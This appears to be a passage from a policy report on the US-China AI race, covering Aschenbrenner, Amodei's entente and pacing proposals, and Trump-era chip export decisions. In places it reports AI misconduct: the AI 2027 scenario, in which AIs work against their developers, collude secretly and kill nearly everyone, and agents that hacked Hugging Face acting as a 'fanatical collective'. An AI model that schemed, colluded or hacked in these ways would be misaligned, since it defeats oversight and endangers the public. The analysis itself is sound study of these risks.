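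Aschenbrenner also predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. It is hard to say whether they did, because successful espionage leaves no public record. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) nevertheless says that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier laboratories, and War on the Rocks (2025) describes Chinese industrial espionage against them as "an active siege". Before Aschenbrenner wrote, prosecutors had charged a Chinese national with stealing AI code from Google.

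But DeepSeek's R1 suggests that China did not need theft to stay close. Aschenbrenner had listed reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, among the techniques that laboratories should guard, and he thought China would get stuck without such breakthroughs when training data ran out. R1 relied heavily on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released R1 within months of OpenAI's first model of that type and published the method, and nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek stole OpenAI's algorithms. If Chinese researchers can rediscover such ideas this quickly, tighter security at American laboratories will preserve less of the lead than he hoped.

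The government project that Aschenbrenner predicted had not appeared by late 2026, and private companies still ran the frontier laboratories. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) observed that the state had played a much smaller part in AI than in nuclear weapons and space exploration. Aschenbrenner expected the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, so he may still be right about this too.

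### What if the lead is short, or the advantage gradual?

Aschenbrenner's own figures show that the military value of an AI lead depends heavily on its length. He imagines superintelligence compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade, a little over ten times the usual pace. At ten times the usual pace, a two-year lead in AI would equal 20 years of ordinary weapons development, about the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. A two-month lead would equal less than two years of development, a gap that armies routinely face.

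He says that a lead of mere months could be decisive. That would require AI to improve so sharply that one country had superhuman hackers while the other still had roughly human-level systems. This is a much stronger assumption than fast progress, and the Gulf War comparison doesn't support it.

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 put China two to eight months behind in frontier models, depending on who measures and what they measure. Most of that range is shorter than the six-month safety delay he has in mind, so by his standards the United States is close to the dangerous case, in which nobody has time to be careful. If China stays a few months behind, an American victory may never become clear, in which case the deal would not happen either.

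Aschenbrenner's urgency about racing and his pessimism about a treaty both depend on the advantage from AGI coming quickly. If it came gradually, the case for racing would be weaker, because a country in second place could adapt before the leader overpowered it. The case against a treaty would be weaker too, because cheating would bring only a modest gain at first and the other government would have time to notice and respond.

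Readers who accept the assumption could still respond to a short lead either by guarding the laboratories better, as Aschenbrenner proposes, or by trying to get both countries to slow down. He thinks cheating rules out a joint slowdown. Whether he is right depends largely on whether inspectors could detect a secret project in time.

### A "Manhattan Project-like program"

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* of 19 November 2024. The first was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members voted for the report. It asked Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders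 before others.

The Review Commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which by the usual definitions is superintelligence. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project largely to stop theft and to make time for safety, but the Commission's recommendation mentions neither.

The members supported their claim that China was racing for AGI with a chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which starts from the premise that a lead in key technologies, especially those that favour the first mover, will tip the balance of power. Jacob Helberg, a member who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, made the same historical argument to Reuters. According to The Decoder, the report described the two countries as "neck and neck" across critical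 technologies, with the United States ahead in AI models and China pursuing numerous efforts of its own, some led by the state and others apparently private.

Garrison Lovely attacked the recommendation the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, calling the evidence "threadbare". He had a point, because a country can have many AI projects without a national drive for AGI. Even Aschenbrenner, who had every reason to find such a drive, treated it as still to come. The first-mover premise is a reason to fear a Chinese AGI programme, but it is not evidence that one exists. An American Manhattan Project could also help cause the Chinese effort it was supposed to beat.

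The evidence that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* influenced the commission's recommendation is thin, although the recommendation came five months later and sounds much like it. The recommendation does not name him, and the commission's members had held a hearing on emerging technologies and competition with China on 1 February 2024, four months before he published. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and says that his essays brought the idea into the mainstream. A commenter on *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, a forum post, suggested that Ivanka Trump's sharing of the essays might have mattered more than the recommendation. Her post shows that the essays had reached the Trump family, but it is not known whether they changed anyone's policy.

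Two later papers, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* and *America's Superintelligence Project*, cite the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation as a sign of growing official interest. The second also cites Aschenbrenner. The Commission's March 2026 working paper, *Two Loops*, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but concentrates on the data that Chinese manufacturers collect as they use AI. It warns that this data could give China an advantage even if the United States succeeded in restricting the computing power for training models.

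### Would rivals sit still?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, accepts that superintelligence could decide the balance of power but warns against a bid for outright dominance, because they expected rivals to sabotage it. Four years earlier, Schmidt's commission had urged the United States to win. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

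They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country tried to seize a decisive advantage, others would disrupt its project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, attacking data centres. The three think the leading AI powers are already in this position, since data centres are large and easy to damage. They still want the United States to compete in AI for its economy and armed forces, and to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists.

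In a footnote, Aschenbrenner also predicts a big incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before it is too late. But he hopes to get through the dangerous period quickly and offer a deal near the end, while Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage should deter a bid for dominance from the start. Their approach requires a government to notice a rival's breakthrough in time to sabotage it, and a better algorithm running in an ordinary data centre may give no visible sign. A government that is unsure might strike too early, at a harmless project, or too late. The two countries therefore have a reason to talk even without trust, since each needs to know what the other would regard as an attack or a bid for dominance.

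*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, follows a fictional American company as its models automate AI research. It forecasts, with large uncertainty, that the milestones from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence could be reached within months of each other in 2027. China steals the weights of one of the company's models, much as Aschenbrenner feared. The company later finds signs that its newest model is working against it, and the story has two endings, depending on whether an oversight committee decides to slow down.

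In the ending where the committee keeps racing, the United States and China eventually make peace. Their AI systems negotiate the treaty and design a joint successor to enforce it. But neither government controls its system, and the treaty serves the interests of the AIs, which later kill nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee goes back to models it can understand, pools the computing power of American companies and builds a superintelligence that obeys it. That system also makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The public terms provide for peace and let China keep its territory, but the two systems also make a secret agreement that brings down the Communist Party.

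In *AI 2027*, a deal offers no protection if the governments cannot trust the AI systems that negotiate and enforce it. Even the happier ending would give a Chinese official little reason to sign one. The scenario is fiction, not evidence of how Beijing would behave, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues did not present the slowdown as their recommended policy. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, published later by their organisation, the AI Futures Project, named two core priorities for the next two or three years: helping the government understand what is happening in AI, and preparing to coordinate with adversaries. Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer its deal when victory was in sight, whereas the AI Futures Project wants preparations to begin before anyone knows who is winning.

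## Why did lab leaders call it a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI?

Aschenbrenner expected the government to take charge of AGI. The heads of the leading companies wanted to keep building it themselves, and from July 2024 they argued that Washington should help them because dictatorships would lead in AI if democracies did not. This argument also justified developing a technology they considered dangerous, since stopping would only leave it to someone worse, and it supported their requests for electricity, chip controls and lighter regulation.

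### Altman's two futures

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in the Washington Post on 25 July 2024 that the contest between democratic and authoritarian AI had only two possible outcomes. In one, the United States and its allies would spread AI's benefits and open up access to it. In the other, nations or movements with different values would "use AI to cement and expand their power" (quoted in Losey, 2024, *The Future of AI*).

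The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists four requests from Altman: better security, more infrastructure, a trade policy for AI and new international norms. He wanted government and industry to build data centres and power plants together, and Washington to clarify how export controls would apply to AI companies' business abroad. The norms would deal particularly with safety, and he wrote that setting them would require an ongoing dialogue with China, which he saw as compatible with beating it.

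"Democratic AI" in this essay meant AI from companies in democracies, not AI that voters would control. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* pointed to an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

### How the entente would work

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, gave the idea a strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Most of the essay is about medicine and poverty, where he expected AI to do good almost by default. He saw no such tendency in politics, because AI could improve propaganda and surveillance as easily as it could inform citizens. Democracies would therefore have to secure a good outcome themselves. He called his plan an "entente", a term he took from work at RAND, and it has four steps:

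1. A coalition of democracies secures its own supply of chips and builds powerful AI quickly. Meanwhile it blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making tools. This gives it a clear lead, perhaps only for a time.
2. The coalition uses its lead to gain military superiority.
3. It offers a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries, provided that they support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compared this with Atoms for Peace, the programme under which Eisenhower's America shared civilian nuclear technology.
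4. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated. They eventually do better by giving up the competition and taking the same deal than by holding out against a stronger coalition.

Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei expected a deal with China after the democracies had gained the upper hand. But Aschenbrenner would have promised not to interfere in China's affairs, whereas Amodei's coalition would promote democracy and try to get uncensored information into autocracies. To get the benefits, the Chinese Communist Party would have to accept a threat to its rule, so the fourth step is much less likely to work on China than on a small country that wants better medicine.

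In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one thinks of China. He argued that nobody knows how to control AGI, so a coalition that rushed to build it would be more likely to lose control of it than to gain military superiority. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* adds that a pathogen designed with AI would threaten people inside and outside the coalition, and that a closed group would struggle to verify what outsiders were doing.

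Tegmark's objection is the more damaging, because a coalition that could not control its AI would have nothing to offer or threaten with. Amodei answered, in an argument he developed over the next two years, that a lead would give the democracies time to solve the control problem.

### Why DeepSeek did not change his mind

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many people concluded that the chip controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei said the controls were even more important than they had been a week before.

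He first estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a cheaper model some months after the American ones was to be expected. He also denied that DeepSeek had done for a few million dollars what cost American companies billions, noting that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions to train. He argued that laboratories spend such savings on training smarter models, so efficiency does not reduce the demand for chips.

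Amodei expected AI to surpass almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. Building it would take millions of chips, far more than China could smuggle. If China got them anyway, both countries would have such systems, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. If the controls held, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, that lead might become permanent. He said the aim was to deny China military dominance, not the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

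Anthropic repeated the message to governments throughout 2025. After the Paris AI summit in February, it asked for the next summit to make "the need for democracies to keep the lead" central. In December, Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, testified for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He said that chips and the tools for making them were the most important factor governments could control, and that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or fast enough to extend the lead (Chhabra, 2025).

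The forecast of a world with only one AI power has not come true so far. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the leading American laboratories were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The gap might be smaller without the controls, but they have not produced the wide lead that his argument requires.

### Can safety come from second place?

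In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that a lead could make AI safer. He thought it untenable to stop or even substantially slow development, because authoritarian countries would carry on. But if democracies withheld chips and chip-making tools from those countries for a few years, he argued, they could use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably first. He asked governments to ban such sales, give AI to democratic armies and intelligence agencies, and regulate AI companies at home. According to The Decoder, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their adversaries.

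He was sceptical of talks and of most international cooperation on AI, but made an exception for cooperation against biological weapons, because dictators also fear epidemics.

In September 2026, Sarah Heck of Anthropic said, "You cannot do safety from second place." Taken literally, this is wrong. A company in second place can test its models and delay a release as well as the leader can, but it cannot set the pace for everyone else or study the most advanced systems before anyone deploys them. Amodei (2026) makes a more careful claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, saying that good practices spread best from the leading company but still spread to some extent from others, as rivals copy them to attract staff and customers.

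The claim also treats a company's lead and its country's lead as the same thing. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead of China's, but Anthropic is only two months ahead of OpenAI and Google. If Anthropic spent six months on safety, OpenAI or Google would overtake it in the third month, even though China would still be behind. Only a rule or agreement that binds every American company would let them use the country's lead for safety work.

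How a country gets its lead matters too, because racing ahead brings dangerous systems closer. Amodei admits that being in front "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety, and that the safety race does not justify the race to superintelligence while even the best safety practices fall short. Export controls avoid this drawback because they lengthen the lead by slowing China down. The argument for a lead is strongest when it relies on them, provided that the controls work and someone uses the extra time for safety.

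### How have the companies spent their leads?

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and its new policy was not to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This follows from Heck's principle but also exposes a weakness in it, because the new policy lets Anthropic continue when its rivals are close, which is when companies cut corners most.

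The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models for a little more than two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and that it held back its largest planned training run for longer. Anthropic, which had had less severe incidents, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer. These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a short time and keep its position. But both companies paused to fix something that had already gone wrong, rather than because their position allowed them to slow down.

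Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, comes closer to what Amodei had described. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China. Anthropic was in more immediate danger of falling behind Google, an American rival that had released four frontier models since mid-October and said the latest ranked first on an index of coding agents.

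Anthropic also set a 14-day wait before each new frontier model could help build its successors. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. So even the company that argues hardest for using a lead to be cautious delays much less on its own than it thinks every company should be required to.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought a slight moderation was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was that the agents that hacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

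Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of AI development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He said a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong.

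Amodei described four levels of possible agreement with China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that they rise from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he modeled on SALT, the American-Soviet arms talks that capped missile numbers. He combined this with tighter chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

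In principle, the United States can slow down and widen its lead at the same time if China slows down more, though the column in The New Indian Express objects that it cannot easily do both. The column's better point comes from a preprint by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its supply of chips shrinks. On that model, showing Beijing evidence of what went wrong at OpenAI would do more for a joint slowdown than another round of chip controls, yet Amodei gave incident data one sentence and chips three paragraphs. The model does not measure how afraid Chinese leaders are, which American officials would need to find out.

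Amodei's position on talks had nevertheless changed considerably since January. In Part 2 he welcomed the incident channel Trump and Xi had agreed on, and asked the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Like the Biden administration, he wants talks that do not depend on other issues, such as export controls. He still rejects an outright pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

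Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when energy, factories and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, it is not obvious that the United States would still control it.

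### Replies from Altman and Sacks

Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. He wanted to pace AI development without stopping it. He sought a "narrow middle path" between losing control of AI and letting one company, person or country become too powerful, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*. Amodei had asked for a waiver from antitrust rules, which can forbid competitors from agreeing on how fast they develop a product, but Altman said companies did not need to wait for a waiver or legislation before they began to reassure the public.

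David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, told the two companies, "You guys are the frontier." He said they could agree not to build superintelligence if their unreleased models were really dangerous, but that demanding their preferred regulations in exchange for slowing down would amount to blackmailing the public.

Sacks was right that the two companies could do a lot without Congress, as their own pauses had shown. But a promise between them would not bind Google, Meta or xAI, and it would last only as long as both kept it. His reply is also hard to reconcile with the argument that the United States must win the AI race. If China is so close that the government must not slow the laboratories down, a voluntary slowdown would put the American lead at just as much risk.

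### Alexandr Wang's two warnings

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post. According to Transformer, it read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang's company at the time, Scale AI, worked for the American military. Two months later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, and that summer he became Meta's head of AI.

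On 22 November 2026, Wang published a different kind of warning after news that an Anthropic mathematician, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He argued that AI research was much less demanding than such a proof, so AI would soon automate it. He found it hard to imagine that people could control unconstrained self-improvement, or a system a thousand times smarter than they are. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as rejecting a "handover" of society to AI. He called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely.

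*Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, The Free Press Journal's point-by-point summary of the essay, does not mention China. Wang had warned in 2025 that America might lose the race, but in 2026 he warned that everyone might lose control, whoever was ahead. He did not withdraw the earlier warning, and the two are compatible because a person can want America ahead and also want a limit that applies to everyone.

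He was vague about what should change. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that, the day after the essay, he praised Meta for delaying its Muse model by months and noted that Mark Zuckerberg wanted all laboratories to use most of their computing power for customers rather than for self-improvement. That rule would suit Meta, which has billions of users and trails Anthropic and OpenAI in automating research.

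### Who profits from the contest?

Critics have long said that the China argument benefits the companies that make it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for instance, used it in an essay against AI safety regulation, according to Transformer.

OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025, for Trump's AI action plan, is the clearest case. It warned that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing" and called DeepSeek state-controlled. It then asked the government to:

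- shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal agencies;
- confirm that companies may train models on copyrighted works under the fair use doctrine, without the owners' permission;
- help to build data centres and the power supply for them;
- use export policy to spread American AI among friendly countries and keep Chinese AI out;
- adopt AI faster in its own agencies.

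Each of these would have saved OpenAI money or brought it customers, but some had more to do with China than others. The request for power follows fairly directly from the aim of having the best models, because training large ones takes a great deal of electricity. The copyright request is harder to justify. OpenAI argued that the race would be effectively over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not. But companies can also pay for data, so much of the issue was price.

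In September 2026, critics accused the companies of self-interest for asking to slow down. Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the 2008 housing crash, said a slowdown would protect incumbents just as their competitors were catching up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to pace it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading when it announced its training delay in November. The rise may have had other causes, but investors apparently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

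The charge of greed cannot settle which policy is right if racing and slowing down both count as evidence for it. It is still a reason to check whether a company also supports measures that hurt its own business. The companies say they do. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from China. Amodei has put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars, though the ban also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Anthropic's models. OpenAI's 2025 submission contained no comparable sacrifice.

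## How did the Trump administration define winning?

The Trump administration made AI "dominance" the aim of federal policy in its first week but never defined the word exactly. Mostly it meant that the world should run on American chips and models. That left open how much of this technology China should be allowed to buy, and the administration changed its position several times. For most of its first two years, it also treated safety rules as a threat to the American lead, whereas by September 2026 Amodei wanted to use part of that lead for work on safety.

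### Dominance becomes policy

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. He issued a replacement three days later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*. The new order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global AI dominance to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. The order's criticisms were of domestic policy, including what it called "engineered social agendas" in AI systems, according to the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership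 in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities. The first was to make American AI the global "gold standard", and the others were to avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI and make sure that workers benefited.

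Vance refused to sign the summit's closing statement, according to Deseret News (2025), though China signed it. In his Paris speech, transcribed in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused authoritarian governments of spreading propaganda and of stealing AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and promised to block such efforts "full stop". He did not propose talking to them about the dangers of AI. Two months later, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, noted that the administration had not yet indicated whether it would continue Biden's AI dialogue with Beijing.

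### What does the Action Plan count as victory?

The White House published *Winning the Race* (2025), the plan Trump had ordered, on 23 July. Three people signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser; David Sacks, his AI adviser; and Marco Rubio, secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They wrote that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race.

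America's AI Action Plan sets no end point for the race comparable to the Moon landing. It never mentions AGI or superintelligence, although Aschenbrenner and Amodei had made reaching them first the main reason to race. It comes closest to defining dominance in its introduction, which predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. By that definition, the winner is the country with the biggest AI industry and the most users.

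This is a plausible account of how standards spread. If most developers write software for American chips, newcomers have good reason to do the same, and American technology becomes the default without any formal decision. But the account works less well for military power. Exporting chatbots widely does not give a country better drones, and a rival that exports little can still build excellent ones for itself. The plan therefore has separate measures for the armed forces, including a test ground for autonomous systems and priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency.

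The first of the plan's three pillars is innovation, which for the administration largely means deregulation. Federal agencies were to repeal rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI-related money. Under this pillar, winning also means using AI rather than inventing it. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio saw slow adoption in large organisations, especially in health care, as a bigger problem than a lack of better models, and they recommended a "try-first" culture.

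The second pillar is infrastructure. The White House wanted faster permits for data centres, federal land to build them on, more electricity and more American chip factories. It compared the United States unfavourably with China, which had rapidly expanded its grid while American capacity had stagnated since the 1970s.

The third pillar is about other countries. Its full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in a database of AI policies, contains three strands that matter for China:

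- **Exports.** The United States should sell its "full AI technology stack", from chips to applications, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Failing to meet the demand would be "an unforced error" because the buyers would turn to America's rivals.
- **Chip controls.** The Commerce Department should work with the intelligence agencies to catch smugglers, and look into using location features on advanced chips to check that they are not in "countries of concern". It should also control the parts of chipmaking machines, because existing rules covered mainly the complete systems. If allies undercut these controls, Washington should use tariffs against them, or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology.
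- **International bodies.** American diplomats should use their positions in organisations such as the United Nations and the G20 to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. The plan objects to burdensome regulations, vague codes of conduct and Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition.

Two weeks later, Kratsios made the export pitch in South Korea, at a meeting of ministers from APEC, a group of Pacific economies that includes China. He said the United States meant to remain the leader in AI and to be "the global partner of choice" (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, White House text). The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* calls the plan's tone towards partners "somewhat antagonistic", because they appear mostly as customers or as obstacles to bring into line. An alliance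 that relies on tariffs against members who sell to China is fragile, particularly if China offers those members decent models for free.

The plan's support for open-weight models is also hard to reconcile with its chip controls. The White House wants American open models because they could become global standards, which it says gives them "geostrategic value". But anyone can download an open model, including the Chinese laboratories that the chip rules are meant to hold back. Supporting open models makes sense as a way to win users, but it does little to help the United States keep a lead in models and may shorten that lead.

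### No to the United Nations, nothing about Beijing

The Action Plan does not recommend for or against risk talks with China. Its remarks on foreign rules are all about international bodies, where dozens of governments negotiate and the United States can be outvoted. Two-country talks cannot produce an agreement without US consent. An official could therefore fully accept the plan's section on international bodies and still meet Chinese experts in Geneva to discuss AI risks.

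The plan does address some dangers. It notes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and calls for research into controlling AI systems, mainly so that the armed forces can rely on them. It calls for laboratories that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, and for work with allies and partners to spread such screening abroad. It also predicts that the risks found in American frontier models will soon appear in adversaries' models. That would give American officials something useful to tell their Chinese counterparts, but the plan cites it only as a reason for the government to test models with their developers.

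Kratsios told a United Nations debate that September that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, Axios (2025) reported. He also called existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster, an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS points out that this was a change from the plan in July, when the administration wanted to outargue China inside international bodies. By September it wanted those bodies to do as little as possible, which leaves China more room in them.

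The administration rejected outside authority over American AI, but even then it did not oppose all international action on AI. The day before the Security Council debate, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance. In a statement to the UN committee on disarmament, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" but predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements.

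Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026 and warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June a State Department official still opposed global standards but saw value in coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). By then Trump and Xi had agreed to begin talks on AI safety. The agreement was consistent with the policy on global governance, since the talks gave no international body any power over American companies. It was harder to reconcile with Kratsios's description of existential risk, because a government that thinks the largest dangers are ideological has little to discuss beyond hackers, terrorists and accidents.

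### Should China run on American chips?

The Action Plan called for denying foreign adversaries access to advanced computing power. Just over a week before the plan came out, Nvidia had announced that the administration would let it resume selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with Biden's October 2023 export rules. The H20 has modest processing power but fast memory, so it is poorly suited to training large models but quite good for running them. The plan did not specify which chips were advanced enough to deny.

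Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wanted China and the rest of the world to stay on American hardware. Sacks judged the race by market share, and would have considered it won if most of the world's AI ran on American technology in five years. Developers learn and build on CUDA, the software that comes with Nvidia's chips, so switching to another supplier means rewriting a lot of code. If Washington cut Chinese developers off from Nvidia, they would rewrite their code for Huawei's chips, and Huawei could then sell the result to other countries. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

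Officials and members of Congress who favoured denial thought that computing power was the main thing Chinese laboratories lacked. They could cite Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department and told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

The disagreement depends partly on whether an Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to it. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Chinese laboratories will buy both, so the sale gives them more computing power and takes no business from Huawei for now. Kessler's figure suggests this was true in 2025. If Huawei could expand production quickly, Sacks would have the better case, because the sale would take customers and revenue from a growing competitor. Both camps could also be right over different periods, if sales help Chinese laboratories this year and hurt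 Chinese chipmakers in five years.

Officials' jobs did not fully determine which camp they were in. In October 2025, when Trump considered discussing Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with Xi, Rubio and Lutnick reportedly advised against it. Rubio had signed the same plan as Sacks three months earlier. Lutnick was willing to sell China the chip he ranked as Nvidia's fourth best, but not one of its best.

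The administration's decisions went back and forth between the two aims:

| Date | Decision | Terms | What it served |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | No end date; in practice a ban | Lead in models |
| July 2025 | The administration promises to grant H20 licences | Lutnick describes it as part of a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets | Market share and trade |
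| August 2025 | It begins to grant them | Nvidia agrees to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue | Market share and federal income |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 | Approved customers only; 25 per cent for the government; no Blackwell or newer chips | Market share, with part of the lead held back |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department writes the H200 decision into its rules | Case-by-case licences; testing in the United States; sales to China limited to half of those to American customers | Market share, with a limit to protect American supply |

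The December decision was a much larger step than the one in July. By the Commerce Department's measure of processing power, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, and it can both train and run large models. Someone who accepted H20 sales because the chip was weak could not defend H200 sales for the same reason.

The payments to the government and the magnet deal also changed the purpose of the controls. A 25 per cent fee does not make a chip any safer for China to have, so there is no security reason to charge one. Biden's officials had refused to bargain over technology controls, but in July 2025 Lutnick presented a chip licence as part of a trade. The trade linked chips to minerals rather than to AI risk, but Beijing now had reason to think that it could get chips by bargaining.

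In August 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and according to Bessent, China later ordered few H200s. This weakens the arguments of both camps in Washington. If a lack of chips were the main thing holding Chinese laboratories back, their government should have welcomed the sales. It was apparently more worried about staying dependent on Nvidia, which suggests that Sacks was right about what the sales would do to Chinese chipmakers. But it also means that his strategy fails, because the strategy requires China to accept that dependence.

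### A "hoax" and a new name for AI

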